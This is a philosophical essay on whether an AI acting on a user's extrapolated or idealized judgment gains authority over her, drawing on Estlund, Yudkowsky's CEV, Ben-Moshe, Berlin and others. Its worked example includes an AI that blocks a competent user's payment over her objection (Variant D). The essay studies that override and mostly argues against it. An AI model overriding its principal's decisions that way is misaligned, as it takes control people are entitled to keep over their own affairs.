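# Whether an AI that follows a person's idealized judgment gains authority over that person

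## Estlund's objection and the proposal that seems to avoid it

Political philosophers have argued since Plato about whether superior knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. Plato wanted philosophers to govern because he thought ordinary people could not acquire the wisdom to rule. John Stuart Mill, a democrat in most respects, wanted educated citizens to have more votes than others. In a much-discussed reply to both, the American philosopher David Estlund argues that a person may know exactly what should be done and still have no right to make anyone else do it.

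Since the early 2000s, some writers on AI have proposed that a very capable system should aim at what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, even where that differs from what they ask for. Such a system would know much more than the people it served, so Estlund's objection seems to apply to it directly. But its defenders can answer, as Plato's philosophers could not, that the system follows the person's own judgment, only better informed. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could complain of living under her own authority.

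### What authority is, and where a doctor gets it

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) defines authority as the moral power of one agent to require or forbid actions by others through commands. A state has legitimacy when it may permissibly issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. If a state's demand for taxes does not create a moral duty for a citizen to pay, the state lacks authority over her on that point. If the state does wrong by jailing her for not paying, it acts illegitimately. A state can lack both authority and legitimacy and still be enormously powerful, because power in the ordinary sense is not a moral property.

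Both ideas also apply to an AI, even though it is not a state. One can ask whether its instruction gives a person a duty to comply, and whether it may rightly stop her if she does not.

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, distinguishes authority from two things easily mistaken for it. A citizen has a duty not to murder, but she had that duty before any law forbade murder, so the law's authority does not explain it. She may also have good reason to obey because the police will otherwise arrest her, but that is a reason to avoid the police. The law exercises authority only where she must do something because the law requires it. Viehoff adds that this duty holds in at least some cases where the directive is mistaken. A command with authority can therefore still bind someone who knows it is wrong, whereas advice loses its point once the listener discovers the mistake.

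Viehoff defines expertise as being more reliable than someone else on a given subject. The greater reliability can come from deeper understanding, better training or just having seen documents that the other person has not, and nobody has to recognize the expert as one. By this undemanding standard, a program that has read all of a person's bank statements may well be more expert on her finances than she is.

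Defenders of expert rule usually begin with the example of a doctor. Nobody would settle a life-and-death medical decision by a vote. Most people know too little, and it seems obvious that the few who know enough should decide. Estlund agrees that it makes sense to defer to someone we have reason to think is a medical expert. But he says that what mainly entitles a doctor to treat us is that we have agreed to it. The doctor's knowledge explains why consenting is wise, but it doesn't replace consent. If two surgeons are equally skilled, only the one whose form the patient signed may operate. A surgeon who removes the appendix of a competent patient who refused has done wrong, even if the surgeon was right that it needed to come out.

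Politics lacks this resource, because most people have never consented to the government that rules them. Something else must supply the authority, if there is any, and expertise has long been the tempting candidate. (Estlund's own candidate is what he calls normative consent, the idea that authority can exist where it would be wrong to refuse consent to it.)

### The argument for rule by the knowers

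Estlund's word for government by those who know best is "epistocracy". Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the case for it roughly as follows:

1. There are true standards for judging political decisions, and they do not depend on the procedure that produced the decisions.
2. In any political community, a small group of people knows those standards, and what they require, better than the others do.
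3. If some people know better in this way, they should have political authority over the others.
4. So those people should have political authority over the others.

Many democrats reject the first premise because they think political questions are matters of preference, with no right answers. Others reject the second because they think political wisdom is spread evenly. Estlund accepts both premises. He uses "true" in a minimal sense, so that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Someone who denies even that has no grounds for criticizing any government, democratic or not. He accepts the second premise because we all think that some people are much worse judges of politics than others, which implies that some are better.

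Estlund rejects the third premise, the step from knowing to ruling. He calls this step the expert/boss fallacy and replies to anyone who takes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Lippert-Rasmussen doubts in a footnote that "fallacy" is the right word. Once the third premise is written down, the argument is valid, so any fault in it must be a false claim about what confers authority. This seems right as a point of logic, though Estlund's label suits people who move from "I know best" to "I should rule" without noticing that they have used a premise. Whether or not the label fits, anyone who rejects the third premise should be able to explain why it is false.

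### Two reasons for rejecting the step

Estlund gives two explanations, and he tends to run them together.

One of Estlund's arguments is that no believable principle gives people the right to rule because they know best. He made this point most directly in 2006, in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan for the online magazine Cato Unbound. Caplan had argued that voters are irrational about economics, and that economists and college graduates ought to have more say because they know better. Estlund considered a principle that would support this conclusion, that whoever in fact knows best what should be done may make laws accordingly and impose them by force. He pointed out that, under this principle, we could settle whether Catholics have a right to rule everyone else just by deciding whether Catholicism is correct. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to decide.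 Only a committed theocrat will accept this, and the argument is no better when it is made for economists.

His other explanation concerns what the people being ruled can accept. Suppose that a citizen holds a false religion and that another religion is true, including what it implies about law. If knowers should rule, then the adherents of the true religion should rule her, even though she does not believe that they are the knowers. Their being right is a reason for her to accept them, but she does not know that they are right, and Estlund thinks that her doubt blocks the inference from their expertise to their authority. He says that the problem is what she believes, not exactly her lack of consent.

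Not every doubt can have this effect, or no government would ever be justified. A racist who thinks that his race should rule will reject any justification that starts from equality, and Estlund gives that objection no weight. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he also gives milder examples, such as an objector who complains that the arrangement does not make him king or that it gives too much power to the fairies. Estlund therefore requires qualified acceptability, which means that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every point of view except those that are crazy, vicious or disqualified in some similar way. A view can be false and still count. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, atheists could still raise a qualified objection to laws that rest on Catholic doctrine. Estlund declines to say exactly which views are disqualified.

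These two explanations fit different cases. The patient who refuses surgery may fully trust the surgeon's expertise, yet the surgeon still may not operate. For the citizen with the false religion, what matters is what she can reasonably believe, not whether she consents. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, writes that superior knowledge cannot justify coercion "partly because" the other person might not accept that it is superior. The word "partly" leaves room for both explanations.

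In politics, though, Estlund lets qualified acceptability carry nearly all of the weight, and his critics have gone after it.

### Caplan's charge and Lippert-Rasmussen's critique

In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, Estlund writes that "What makes you boss?" can have a good answer, and that a majority that outvotes a minority is a boss too. He denies only that "because I know best" is ever the good answer. Caplan disagrees in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, arguing that "I know best", when true, sounds much more satisfactory than "there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's argument is circular. If "generally acceptable" amounts to "popular", Estlund has assumed democracy in order to defend it. If it does not, Caplan is ready to call the average American's economic views "at least moderately crazy and vicious", in which case the public's objections to rule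 by economists would not count.

The reply, in Cato Unbound's *General Acceptability Doesn’t Presuppose Democracy* (2006), has two parts. First, the test is hypothetical. A claim to expertise passes if it could be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, regardless of whether people have accepted it or how many would. Democracy, by contrast, involves people actually authorizing their laws. Second, the test could have favored rule by experts. Estlund says that if the superior wisdom of economists were acceptable to all reasonable points of view, that would justify their rule, within limits.

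I think most readers would agree that this answers the charge of circularity, but it raises a problem Caplan had already pointed out. He asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund called it too unreasonable to be boss, and Estlund put that question off.

Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the same point with an imagined country where all but a few people are Nazis. Estlund counts Nazi objections as disqualified, so the few can claim superior political judgment without any qualified objection. Qualified acceptability therefore does not rule out government by the wise there. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that Estlund's dispute with other epistocrats is "a family disagreement" about who is too unreasonable to count.

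Estlund had argued against Mill that educated voters might share some hidden bias that outweighs their education, so a reasonable person could refuse to give them extra votes. In a further criticism, Lippert-Rasmussen replies that the general public might have hidden biases as well. Because some voting scheme must exist, he argues, a person cannot reject one scheme on a ground that applies equally to every alternative. He calls this a coherence requirement. Thomas Mulligan later argued more broadly that Estlund's objections to epistocracy are fatal to democracy too.

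Lippert-Rasmussen does not conclude that experts should rule. His own reason for resisting the third premise is that the options open to a ruler depend on who the ruler is. People may resist what experts impose yet comply willingly with a vote they lost, or work harder to carry out a decision they helped make. An expert's best choice from poor options can then be worse than an ordinary electorate's mediocre choice from better ones. He adds an analogy with private life, though he says he cannot rest much on it. Many people think each person should have authority over her own life even if others could make better decisions for her, because running one's own life has a value that can outweigh some loss in the quality of decisions.

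That analogy matters more here than it did to Estlund, because an AI that manages one person's affairs raises the private question first. He later takes up that question in *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund 2019), which starts from a presumption that nobody may interfere with a person's self-regarding choices, meaning roughly those that neither harm others nor trespass on their freedom. Preventing a mistake does not automatically defeat the presumption. Under an exception he calls the competence gap proviso, others may sometimes step in when someone falls below a certain threshold of competence, as young children do, and interference would avert serious enough errors. But a gap in competence is not sufficient by itself, so an agent may not interfere in a quite competent person's choices merely because the agent would choose even better.

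So in private life, general agreement about who knows best does not settle who decides. A widow still has the right to handle her own savings even if everyone in town, including her, agrees that the accountant would handle them better.

### Fred, the boxes and the diamond

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher then at the Singularity Institute, made a proposal that seems to avoid Estlund's objection. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, and the person Fred asks knows this.

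Giving Fred box A does what he asked, but Yudkowsky's intuition is that it does not help him. Yudkowsky explains this in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box and will wish he had chosen the other one. He always wanted the box with the diamond and asked for box A only because he guessed that the diamond was there. Had he known one simple fact, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky uses "decision" for what Fred actually picks and "volition" for the sense in which Fred can be said to want box B.

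To extrapolate a person's volition is to work out what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, names three directions in which the working-out can go. A person can have more factual knowledge: a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring lemonade. She can consider more arguments, as when someone bent on revenge would drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. And she can know herself better. Someone who wants green shoes outlawed, supposedly out of public spirit, might change her mind on seeing how much of her campaign was bitterness toward people who wear them. (Yudkowsky's full proposal combines the extrapolated volitions of all humanity, which raises problems of its own.)

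Some of these operations change a person more than others. Telling Fred which box holds the diamond changes nothing else about him. Yudkowsky measures the difference by what he calls distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious to her. At a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible.

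Yudkowsky thinks people should act on someone else's idealized judgment only when it is a short distance from that person's actual judgment, because we are too bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of meddling in their lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to machines. He imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous and then, when Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing, grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral distinction between killing someone that way and shooting him.

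However, he bases the human rule on the grounds that people extrapolate unreliably and have bad habits of interference. A machine might have neither defect, and if those were the only grounds, the rule would no longer apply to a good enough machine. Estlund's objection would still apply, because Estlund grants from the start that the experts are right and will do what they know to be right. More accurate extrapolation improves the expert but leaves open why expertise should give anyone authority over others.

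Yudkowsky does not claim that his system, or the people who build it, would have any right to command. He calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, and he sees it as an advantage that humanity never turns its destiny over to an "external god". For a single person, the parallel thought would be that Fred has handed his life to nobody and gets what he himself wants.

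### The argument from the person's own judgment

The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe makes a related point about paternalism, which is interfering with someone for her own good and against her present will or values. *Internal and External Paternalism* contrasts two patients. The first is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, and the physician gives it anyway because society regards such beliefs as mistaken. The physician judges the refusal by a standard wholly outside the patient's own values. The second is Mr. R., newly paralyzed after a fall from a horse, who asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request can appeal to Mr. R.'s own long-held values, or to the values he would reach by thinking things through more coherently. Ben-Moshe calls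 the second case internal paternalism and holds that it is easier to justify, because it protects what the person really values and does not impose anyone else's values on her.

"Easier to justify" is a modest claim, and Ben-Moshe does not say that the intern acquires authority over Mr. R. The stronger conclusion takes several more steps. Spelled out for an AI and one competent adult, they might go like this:

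1. A competent adult has authority over her own affairs.
2. Where her present decision differs from the one she would make with better information and reasoning, the better-informed decision has the stronger claim to be her own judgment.
3. An AI can know, reliably enough, what that better-informed decision would be.
4. Whoever acts on a person's own judgment carries out her authority and claims none over her.
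5. So an AI that acts on her better-informed decision, even over her present objection, exercises her authority over herself.

The conclusion describes what can be called self-sourced authority. Plato and Caplan compare different people and argue that those who know more should have more power. This argument is appealing because it instead compares the woman as she is with herself as she would be after reading the file. If she asks what makes the AI boss, its designers can answer that she is the boss, not the AI.

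This argument is a real reply to the complaint that no principle connects knowing with ruling. Its first premise is about as uncontroversial as anything in political philosophy, and it doesn't depend on the claim that knowledge as such confers a right. The reply to the acceptability complaint is good up to a point. An atheist can reject laws that rest on Catholic doctrine because the doctrine is foreign to her, but she can hardly reject her own values on that ground.

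She can reject the third premise, though. "This system knows what you would choose" is a claim that the AI is an expert on the woman herself, and a person can doubt that without being crazy or vicious. Estlund replaced Catholics with economists and found that the argument did not improve, and replacing them with a system that has modeled her mind gives the same result. A defender might compare the AI to a conference interpreter. The interpreter is plainly the expert and the delegate cannot check the translation, yet nobody thinks that interpreters rule delegates. The comparison is fair, except that an interpreter passes on something the delegate has actually said, and stops when the delegate tells her to.

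Under Lippert-Rasmussen's coherence requirement, the woman cannot dismiss the AI's model of her just because it might contain a flaw that nobody has found, since the judgment she formed this morning might contain one too. But her private decision differs from the choice of a voting scheme. A country has to adopt some way of voting, so each scheme must be compared with the others. The decision about her own money is already hers, so anyone who proposes to take it from her must justify doing so. She does not need to prove that her judgment is better than the model's.

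### Whose values, whose word, whose hand

The phrase "her own judgment" covers three separate questions: whose values are the standard for the choice, who gives the verdict on what those values require in the case at hand, and who enforces that verdict when somebody objects.

The standard, the verdict and the enforcement are easy to tell apart in Fred's case. The standard is his wish for a diamond. The verdict, that box B is the one to have, comes from the bystander, who knows where the diamond is. For enforcement, Yudkowsky lists several things the bystander could do: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand over box B regardless, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn from it. These options share the same standard and verdict but differ in how much they let Fred decide. Fred's wish for the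 diamond does not make destroying box A any more respectful.

Fred's case is also unusually favorable to the idea of extrapolated volition, because opening the box will prove the bystander right within seconds. Most decisions that matter to people can't be checked so quickly.

In one such case, Ana has 80,000 euros in savings and an AI that runs her accounts. She tells it to put 60,000 euros into her brother's restaurant. The AI has information that Ana has not taken in, and from what it knows of her, it is 85% sure that a better-informed Ana would refuse. That 85% is its confidence about what she would choose, not about whether the restaurant would fail. Even if the restaurant were likely to fail, a fully informed Ana might invest because she would rather lose the money than let her brother fail without help. She might also decline to invest in a sound business, having realized how much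 she wants the savings for something else.

There are four versions of what happens next:

- **Variant A.** The AI tells Ana what it has found and what it thinks she would decide if she took it in. She repeats the instruction, and it sends the money.
- **Variant B.** Ana is unreachable, and the AI must decide before it can ask her.
- **Variant C.** The AI delays the payment under a rule that Ana signed last year.
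- **Variant D.** Ana has heard the warning and wants to go ahead. The AI blocks the payment over her objection.

In all four variants, the AI applies Ana's standard, not a bank's idea of prudent saving or the AI designers' view of restaurants, and reaches its own verdict about what her values require. Yet hardly anyone would feel the same about all four. In variant A, the AI only advises her, as a good accountant would. Yudkowsky's genie does the same, although Fred stood to lose his life and Ana stands to lose money. In variant B, nobody is objecting, but the AI must still follow either the last thing Ana said or its estimate of what she would say, and neither choice is neutral. In variant C, the AI acts against what Ana wants today, but with her signed agreement from a year ago. Only variant D is an override, an act against a competent person's present, stated decision.

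Authority and legitimacy raise different questions about variant D. Suppose Ana walks into the bank and makes the transfer by hand. If the AI has authority over her in this matter, she has broken a duty to obey it. That is hard to believe, and harder still if the duty is supposed to come from herself. Legitimacy concerns whether the AI was wrong to block her. One can think it was not, perhaps because a pause seems prudent with three quarters of her savings at stake, without thinking that Ana had a duty to obey it.

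The 85% figure matters, but less than it may seem to. If the estimate is well calibrated, about fifteen of every hundred people whom the AI blocks at that level of confidence would have made the same choice with full information. The AI has overruled both their present and better-informed selves, so the argument from their own judgment can't justify blocking them. Suppose the figure rises to 100%. The third premise is then beyond challenge, and the AI is correct, which Estlund was willing to grant about the experts from the beginning. But Ana still says she wants the money sent. To deny that the AI has made itself her boss, a defender of the block has to say that the Ana who would refuse and the Ana who is objecting are one person, and that the first is entitled to overrule the second.

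## Whether the better-informed self is the person herself

We can't say that the better-informed Ana and the objecting Ana are one person until we say who the better-informed Ana is. Ben-Moshe distinguishes two things people can mean by what a person "really" wants.

Ben-Moshe takes a person's true self to be her deepest present values, not a hidden essence. He assumes that most people have a fairly stable core of values and that living by them is an important good. He also assumes that these values are most fully their own because they hold them strongly and build much else on them. A person's ideal self is what she would value under better conditions, for example if she could fully imagine her options or if her values fitted together better. The kind of AI Yudkowsky proposed would try to model this ideal self.

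Evidence about the true self usually comes from the past, such as what Mr. R. told his wife two years before his accident. Evidence about the ideal self is more of a forecast. If Mr. R. asks to die as soon as possible but also says he most wants to see his son get married next year, a more coherent Mr. R. might choose differently. Ben-Moshe admits nobody can know this for certain.

The true self and the ideal self can also disagree. Suppose Ana has put her brother ahead of money all her adult life. Her true self, as far as anyone can tell, would send him the 60,000 euros, while her ideal self, having understood everything in the file, would keep the money. An AI that means to act on "her own judgment" has to choose between them, and the phrase doesn't specify which self is meant.

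The argument for self-sourced authority relies on the ideal self, but some of its appeal comes from the true self. Most people will grant that Ana's deepest values are hers, but it is less obvious that a judgment she has never made is hers. Ben-Moshe replies that the idealization is "very modest", because the ideal self is just the current self with more imagination or more coherence. This reply is convincing for Fred, who needs one fact about a box, but less so as the changes grow. Philosophers have studied the larger changes in a long debate about what makes a life go well.

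### What an informed self would want for her

Many philosophers have thought that a person's good must depend somehow on her own desires. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the goals by which we judge a life should not be "completely alien" to the goals of the person living it. According to full-information theories, the desires that count are the ones she would have if she knew enough.

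Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds such a theory by revising a simple definition in steps. The simplest definition is that something is good for me if I desire it. This fails because I may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. So perhaps my good is what I would desire if I knew all about the thing and its consequences. But I might also need to know about the alternatives and be clever enough to understand what I learn. Some knowledge, such as how a film would affect me, seems to require experience. With these conditions added, my good is what I would desire if I knew about every life open to me, could understand that information, had experienced all of those lives, and reasoned well about how to reach my ends.

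By this point the fully informed self is not much like me. Shemmer imagines an uneducated laborer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and the joy of proving theorems. That self would like a hard problem to work on, but the laborer has no use for one. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong that crazy88 co-wrote about Yudkowsky's proposal, gives a more everyday example. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look.

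The American philosopher Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this difficulty by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help him and milk would not, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. On Railton's view, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, whatever he craves.

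Zhuang objects that an informed self's tastes may have no bearing on the actual person. If a fully informed David would love music but the actual David feels nothing for it, a music festival does the actual David no good. This objection seems too quick, because an informed David advising the actual David can take that indifference into account. But then something must determine how the informed David gets from what he wants for himself to what he wants for the actual David, and Shemmer points out that Railton's theory doesn't supply it. When John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, nobody infers that cleaning is good for the neighbor. An informed self could likewise have wishes about the actual self that are not for the actual self's sake. We could stipulate that the informed self is benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the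 theory was meant to define.

Shemmer instead suggests that, at a minimum, the informed self should give only advice whose justification could be clear to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Advice that fails this test "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". For example, Ana might not understand the AI's reasoning about restaurant leases, but a friend in the trade could understand it and vouch for it.

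Even if this account succeeds, it explains what is good for a person without giving anyone the right to take the milk out of Lonnie's hand. The informed Lonnie wishes that Lonnie wanted something else, but he need not want anyone to take the milk away. Similarly, an informed Ana might wish that the actual Ana would keep her savings and still be furious with a bank that froze them.

### Whether one mind could judge every life

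Critics of full-information theories doubt that there is any such person as the fully informed Ana. David Velleman raised one problem in a 1988 article on the philosopher Richard Brandt, who had proposed that the person whose desires we consult should have the facts vividly in mind. Velleman objected that the same facts can move people differently depending on how someone represents them. Ana could learn about the restaurant trade from a table of failure rates or from a long talk with a bankrupt cook. Both might be accurate and still leave her with different desires, so someone has to choose how to inform her before there is an informed Ana to consult.

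David Sobel goes further in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), calling the whole approach "unworkable". He claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone could try to avoid this problem with amnesia, so that the idealized person forgets each life before living the next and recovers all her memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life from a very different point of view is not like living it, and that the process might drive her insane. She would also give conflicting advice depending on when we consulted her. After such heights of experience, she might regard her ordinary self as we would regard ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

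Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of the article, choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does, because each choice cultivates or stifles the sensibilities needed to appreciate the other. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have no character of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin finds such an advisor hard to imagine but is not persuaded that she is impossible. He adds that the objection applies to knowing everything, and that Rosati might accept the theory if "full information" meant everything that this particular person is capable of knowing.

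Defenders of extrapolated volition can also say that they don't need a perfect advisor. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, philosophers such as Railton want to define a person's good, and a definition has to be right in every case, while an AI needs only a good enough estimate. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This removes the need for amnesia and offers a way to settle disagreements, but they concede it may not deal with the advisor who would rather her ordinary self were dead.

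A parliament is a strange source of authority, even though it may well produce good estimates. Suppose sixty of a hundred simulated Anas vote to keep the savings. The other forty, who are just as well informed and just as much Ana, would send the money. If the AI blocks the payment, it lets a majority of her possible selves overrule the actual Ana.

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. He wants his current values to judge his possible future experiences. This keeps the extrapolated self close to the actual person. But it also means that the less the extrapolated self has changed, the better its claim to speak for him, which is a problem for anyone who hoped it would understand much more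 than he does.

### Whether the informed self speaks for the actual one

Rosati raised another objection, which would stand even if a fully informed advisor were possible. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person can care about. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has the empathy to understand how this hurts them. The actual person has no empathy, so she may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants. Similarly, somebody who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. The person being advised might reply, in Rosati's words, that the informed person is "not really her".

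Rosati doesn't rely too heavily on this reply. Shemmer reports that Rosati thinks the informed self could have some standing without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that it addresses the concerns that made someone want a better view. But Rosati also worries that so many changes could introduce traits the actual person would find repugnant. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by treating a person's ideals for herself as part of what motivates her, so that her informed judgments can take them into account. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for tying a person's good to what that person can care about, and concludes that none succeeds.

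If Sarch is right, theories of well-being have one less constraint to meet, but the argument for self-sourced authority becomes harder to defend. Something could then be good for Ana even though she could never care about it. An AI that pursued it might do her good, but we could hardly say it was carrying out her own judgment.

Another question is why an improved self should have more say than the actual one. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, compares this to checking a watch's battery. We check it because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it ten o'clock, whatever it showed would be right, and we would have no reason to check.

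Enoch was writing about theories of value, but the same choice arises for Ana. If the informed Ana is better at detecting what is good for her, then she is an expert, and Estlund's question about why expertise should give anyone authority applies to her. If instead wanting something is what makes it good for Ana, it's unclear why the wants she would have if informed should count for more than the wants she has. The natural answer is that Ana, like nearly everyone, doesn't want to act on a mistake, which is why she reads files at all. That gives her a reason to listen to the AI, but people who want to avoid mistakes still decide for themselves when they have read enough.

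### Mr. R. and the test of deliberation

Ben-Moshe proposes a test to try to answer the complaint that the informed self is "not really her." He says paternalism can be internal or external in two ways. The first depends on whose values set the standard, as in the earlier contrast between Mr. R. and the Jehovah's Witness. The second depends on whether the person could come to recognize the standard's authority by deliberating. Acceptance caused by a blow to the head, or by anything else that bypasses her reasoning, doesn't count.

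A standard might belong to someone's ideal self even though she could never reach it by thinking. Ben-Moshe says that paternalism should be used with caution in such cases, because she couldn't recognize the values as her own, just as she couldn't if society had imposed them. He thinks interference is easiest to justify when the values are hers and she could reason her way to them.

He himself raises the obvious objection that a patient may resent unwanted treatment as an assault, and may not be consoled to hear that her ideal self would have wanted it. He asks why she should mind this less than having someone else's values forced on her.

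Ben-Moshe answers that it matters whether she could recognize the authority of her ideal self. If she could, he says, the ideal self has authority partly because it judges under better conditions, and partly because it "would endorse the deferral to itself". He compares this to John Davis's suggestion that when a person's preferences conflict over time, we should respect any third preference she has about how to resolve the conflict.

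The comparison is weaker than Ben-Moshe needs. On Davis's proposal, a competent person actually forms the third preference at some point in her life. Ana did something like this in variant C, when she signed a rule that lets the AI delay payments. In variant D, the only preference about whom to defer to comes from a hypothetical Ana who recommends herself. Her recommendation may count, but it does not settle whom to defer to.

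The appeal to deliberation is more persuasive. If Ana could reach the AI's conclusion by thinking about it, she can't easily complain that the values behind it are foreign to her. But the resentful patient objected to somebody treating her body against her will, and that objection is equally strong whether or not the values are foreign to her.

Ben-Moshe's test would permit much less than it first seems to. A doctor who sincerely believes that Mr. R. could change his mind by deliberating must not damage his ability to deliberate. Declining to disconnect the ventilator for now leaves that ability intact. Ben-Moshe also wants doctors to keep talking with the patient and explaining their reasons to others who can hold them accountable. If Mr. R. has talked everything through over a long period and still wants to die, the doctors should accept that this may be what he really values. After that,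 appeals to his true self may be "mere bluff".

This sounds more like a delay for conversation than a right to rule. In Ana's case, the AI might hold the payment for a few days and go through the file with her. But in Variant D she has already heard the warning, and each further conversation that doesn't change her mind is evidence that she couldn't reach the AI's conclusion by deliberating, or that the AI was wrong about her. Ben-Moshe himself says he has offered no specific justification for using internal paternalism, and that its risks may outweigh its benefits. One risk is that the paternalist projects his own values onto someone else's true self, which experiments suggest people tend to do.

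### Berlin and Taylor on the "real" self

Political philosophers argued about a person's "real" will long before anyone proposed modeling it. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that each citizen has a private will and also shares in a general will, which aims at the common good. In his view, a citizen who is outvoted learns that he was mistaken about what the general will was. If his own opinion had won, he would have done something other than what he willed, and so would not have been free. Rousseau notoriously added that if anyone refuses to obey the general will, the community will force him to be free.

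In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned of a great danger in how philosophers divide a person into a "real", rational self and a lower self of passing desires. Someone can then claim to speak for the real self, which may be a nation, a church or a party, and coerce the actual person in its name.

Berlin allowed that it is sometimes possible, and at times justifiable, to coerce people toward a goal they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But he rejected the further claim that they are not really being coerced, because their real selves have willed it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

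His warning is against the fourth premise of the argument for self-sourced authority, that whoever acts on a person's own judgment claims no authority over her. An AI that blocks a payment and admits that it is overruling Ana owes her a justification, but if it tells her that she has blocked the payment herself, it seems to owe her nothing, and she has no one to complain to. The warning does not show that an AI must never block a payment.

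The philosopher Charles Taylor thought that Berlin's followers were so anxious about this danger that they had given up the true idea that people can be wrong about their own purposes. He defends this idea in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). An irrational fear of public speaking may keep a man from a career he wants. Another man may find that his spite is destroying a relationship he cares about much more than he cares about hurting anyone. Their own desires make these people less free, and they may fail to see it. Taylor concludes that what a person says about whether she is doing what she really wants must be open to correction.

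This is surely right, so Ana can't rebut the AI just by insisting that she knows her own mind. But it shows only that she can be wrong, and people's ordinary authority over their own lives would be worth little if it covered only their correct decisions.

Taylor also did not think his argument justified putting anyone in charge. Friends who know us well may be able to advise us, he wrote, but no official body could have a doctrine for setting people on the right path, because people differ too much in what fulfills them. That was more reassuring in 1979 than it is now, because an AI that builds a separate model of each person needs no general doctrine and may know Ana better than her friends do. This may remove Taylor's practical obstacle, but on his account, even knowing someone intimately qualifies a friend only to advise her.

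### Earlier and later selves

The idealized Ana is hypothetical, so a case in which both selves have existed may help. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems remarkably happy. She enjoys peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and turns the pages of mystery novels without following the plot. Dworkin supposes that Margo, while still competent, signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has such an illness, which doctors could treat.

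Dworkin argues for respecting the document because Margo made it when she could still form a view of what made her life worth living, which she can no longer do. Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that the present Margo has interests too. She is comfortable and enjoys her days, so letting her die for convictions she no longer has would harm her.

The dispute continues in medical ethics even though the earlier Margo was a real person who thought about her future and signed the document, neither of which the better-informed Ana has done. Dworkin's argument for the earlier self also depends on the later Margo having lost the capacity to decide. He would not have let the document bind a competent Margo who had changed her mind, and Ana is competent.

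A defender of the AI might instead appeal to doubts about personal identity. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* applies his idea to a young adult, D, with a predisposition to alcoholism. Fifty years later, D may have liver failure and depression, and may be only weakly connected to the person who started drinking. If so, stopping the young D begins to look like preventing harm to someone else, which even Mill would allow. One objection is that D owns all these successive selves and may do as D likes with them. The paper replies that this leaves open *which* D is the owner, since every choice is the choice of D at a particular time.

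Parfit's idea may give the AI a reason to protect Ana's savings. At seventy-five she might have to live on what is left, and her younger self might have no more right to impoverish her than to impoverish a neighbor. But this defense of interference depends on treating the older Ana as something close to another person, so anyone who uses it gives up the claim that Ana is merely ruling herself. It also protects a woman who will probably exist and need to pay rent, whereas the fully informed Ana will never exist and so can't be impoverished. And if fifty years can weaken the connection between a person and her later self, having lived every life open to her would surely weaken it more.

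### What follows if they are one person

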